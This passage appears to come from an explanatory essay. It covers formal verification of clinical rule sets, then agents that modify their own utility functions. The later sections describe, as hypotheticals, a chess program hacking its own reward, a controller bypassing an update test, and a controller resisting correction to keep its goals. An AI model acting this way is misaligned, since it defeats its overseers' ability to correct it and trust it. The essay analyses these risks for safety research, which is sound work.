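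The researchers created 832 sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property, and 612 of the sets violated their property. They compared a solver with random testing and with two language models that read the rules and gave a verdict.

| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 correct rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 |
| Stronger language model | 612 | 0 |
| Smaller language model | 602 | 11 |
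| 1,000 random tests per rule set | 569 | 0 |

Random testing found all the faults that depended on up to four conditions at once, but only 36 percent of those that depended on twelve. Three physicians examined 30 of the rule sets and, by majority vote, identified 16 of 20 violations.

The stronger language model matched the solver's accuracy but took about six seconds per rule set, while the solver took 0.003 seconds. For the simpler rule sets, the solver also has the advantage of returning either a proof that covers every input or a specific patient for whom the rules fail. The researchers also encoded a published guideline for young infants with fever and deliberately left out one blood test. The solver returned the case of a 22-day-old baby whom the faulty rules would send home despite an abnormal result.

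This is close to Asor's update test, since both check whether a set of rules entails a property, and both can be given wrong inputs. If a patient's notes include "on blood thinners" but the language model records that the patient takes none, the rules will approve the conflicting drug, just as the robot drives when its sensor misses a human. The preprint places free text outside the verified layer, describes its guarantee as conditional on the specification and does not claim provably safe AI. The properties also came from a physician, who had to decide what counted as safe. If the physician had left the blood test out of the property as well as the rules, the solver would have returned a proof.

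### Would a system want to keep its rules?

A test can block a proposed change, but whether the system looks for a way around the test depends on what the system is trying to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. Each utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less.

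Suppose the cabinet's controller has a utility function u₁ that gives 0.8 points for each day of normal service and nothing for a day without it. It could switch to u₂, which gives 1 point a day whatever happens. After switching, it would have no reason to serve anyone, and we assume it would stop. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, 0.8 points a day adds up to 8 and 1 point a day adds up to 10. The controller's choice depends on how it evaluates the future.

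| How the controller evaluates the future | Keep u₁ | Switch to u₂ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whichever function it will have then | 8 | 10 | switch |
| By u₁, without anticipating that its behaviour will change | 8 | 8 | either |
| By u₁, anticipating that its behaviour will change | 8 | 0 | keep |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in the last case, when the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Their example of the first case is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to give itself full marks forever. In the second case, the agent may change its goals by accident because it sees no difference between changing them and keeping them.

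Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, showed that an agent of the last kind will not modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every optimal policy for such an agent is essentially non-modifying. The agent may still make changes that don't affect its behaviour, such as speeding up a calculation.

This result protects the utility function but not P. A controller that keeps its utility function may still gain by giving up log entries for speed, as a Gödel machine might. The update test would then be an obstacle, and the controller would gain by bypassing it.

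A system with a motive to keep its goals also has a motive to resist correction. If the utility function counts only openings with a nurse's card, and the hospital replaces its cards with fingerprint readers, the controller will expect a corrected version of itself to score nothing under its current function, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human and the machine share one reward function but only the human knows it. The machine has to learn the function from the human's behaviour, which gives it a reason to accept correction. A proof that such a machine is beneficial would need assumptions about how people's actions reveal what they want, and the update test cannot check those assumptions either.
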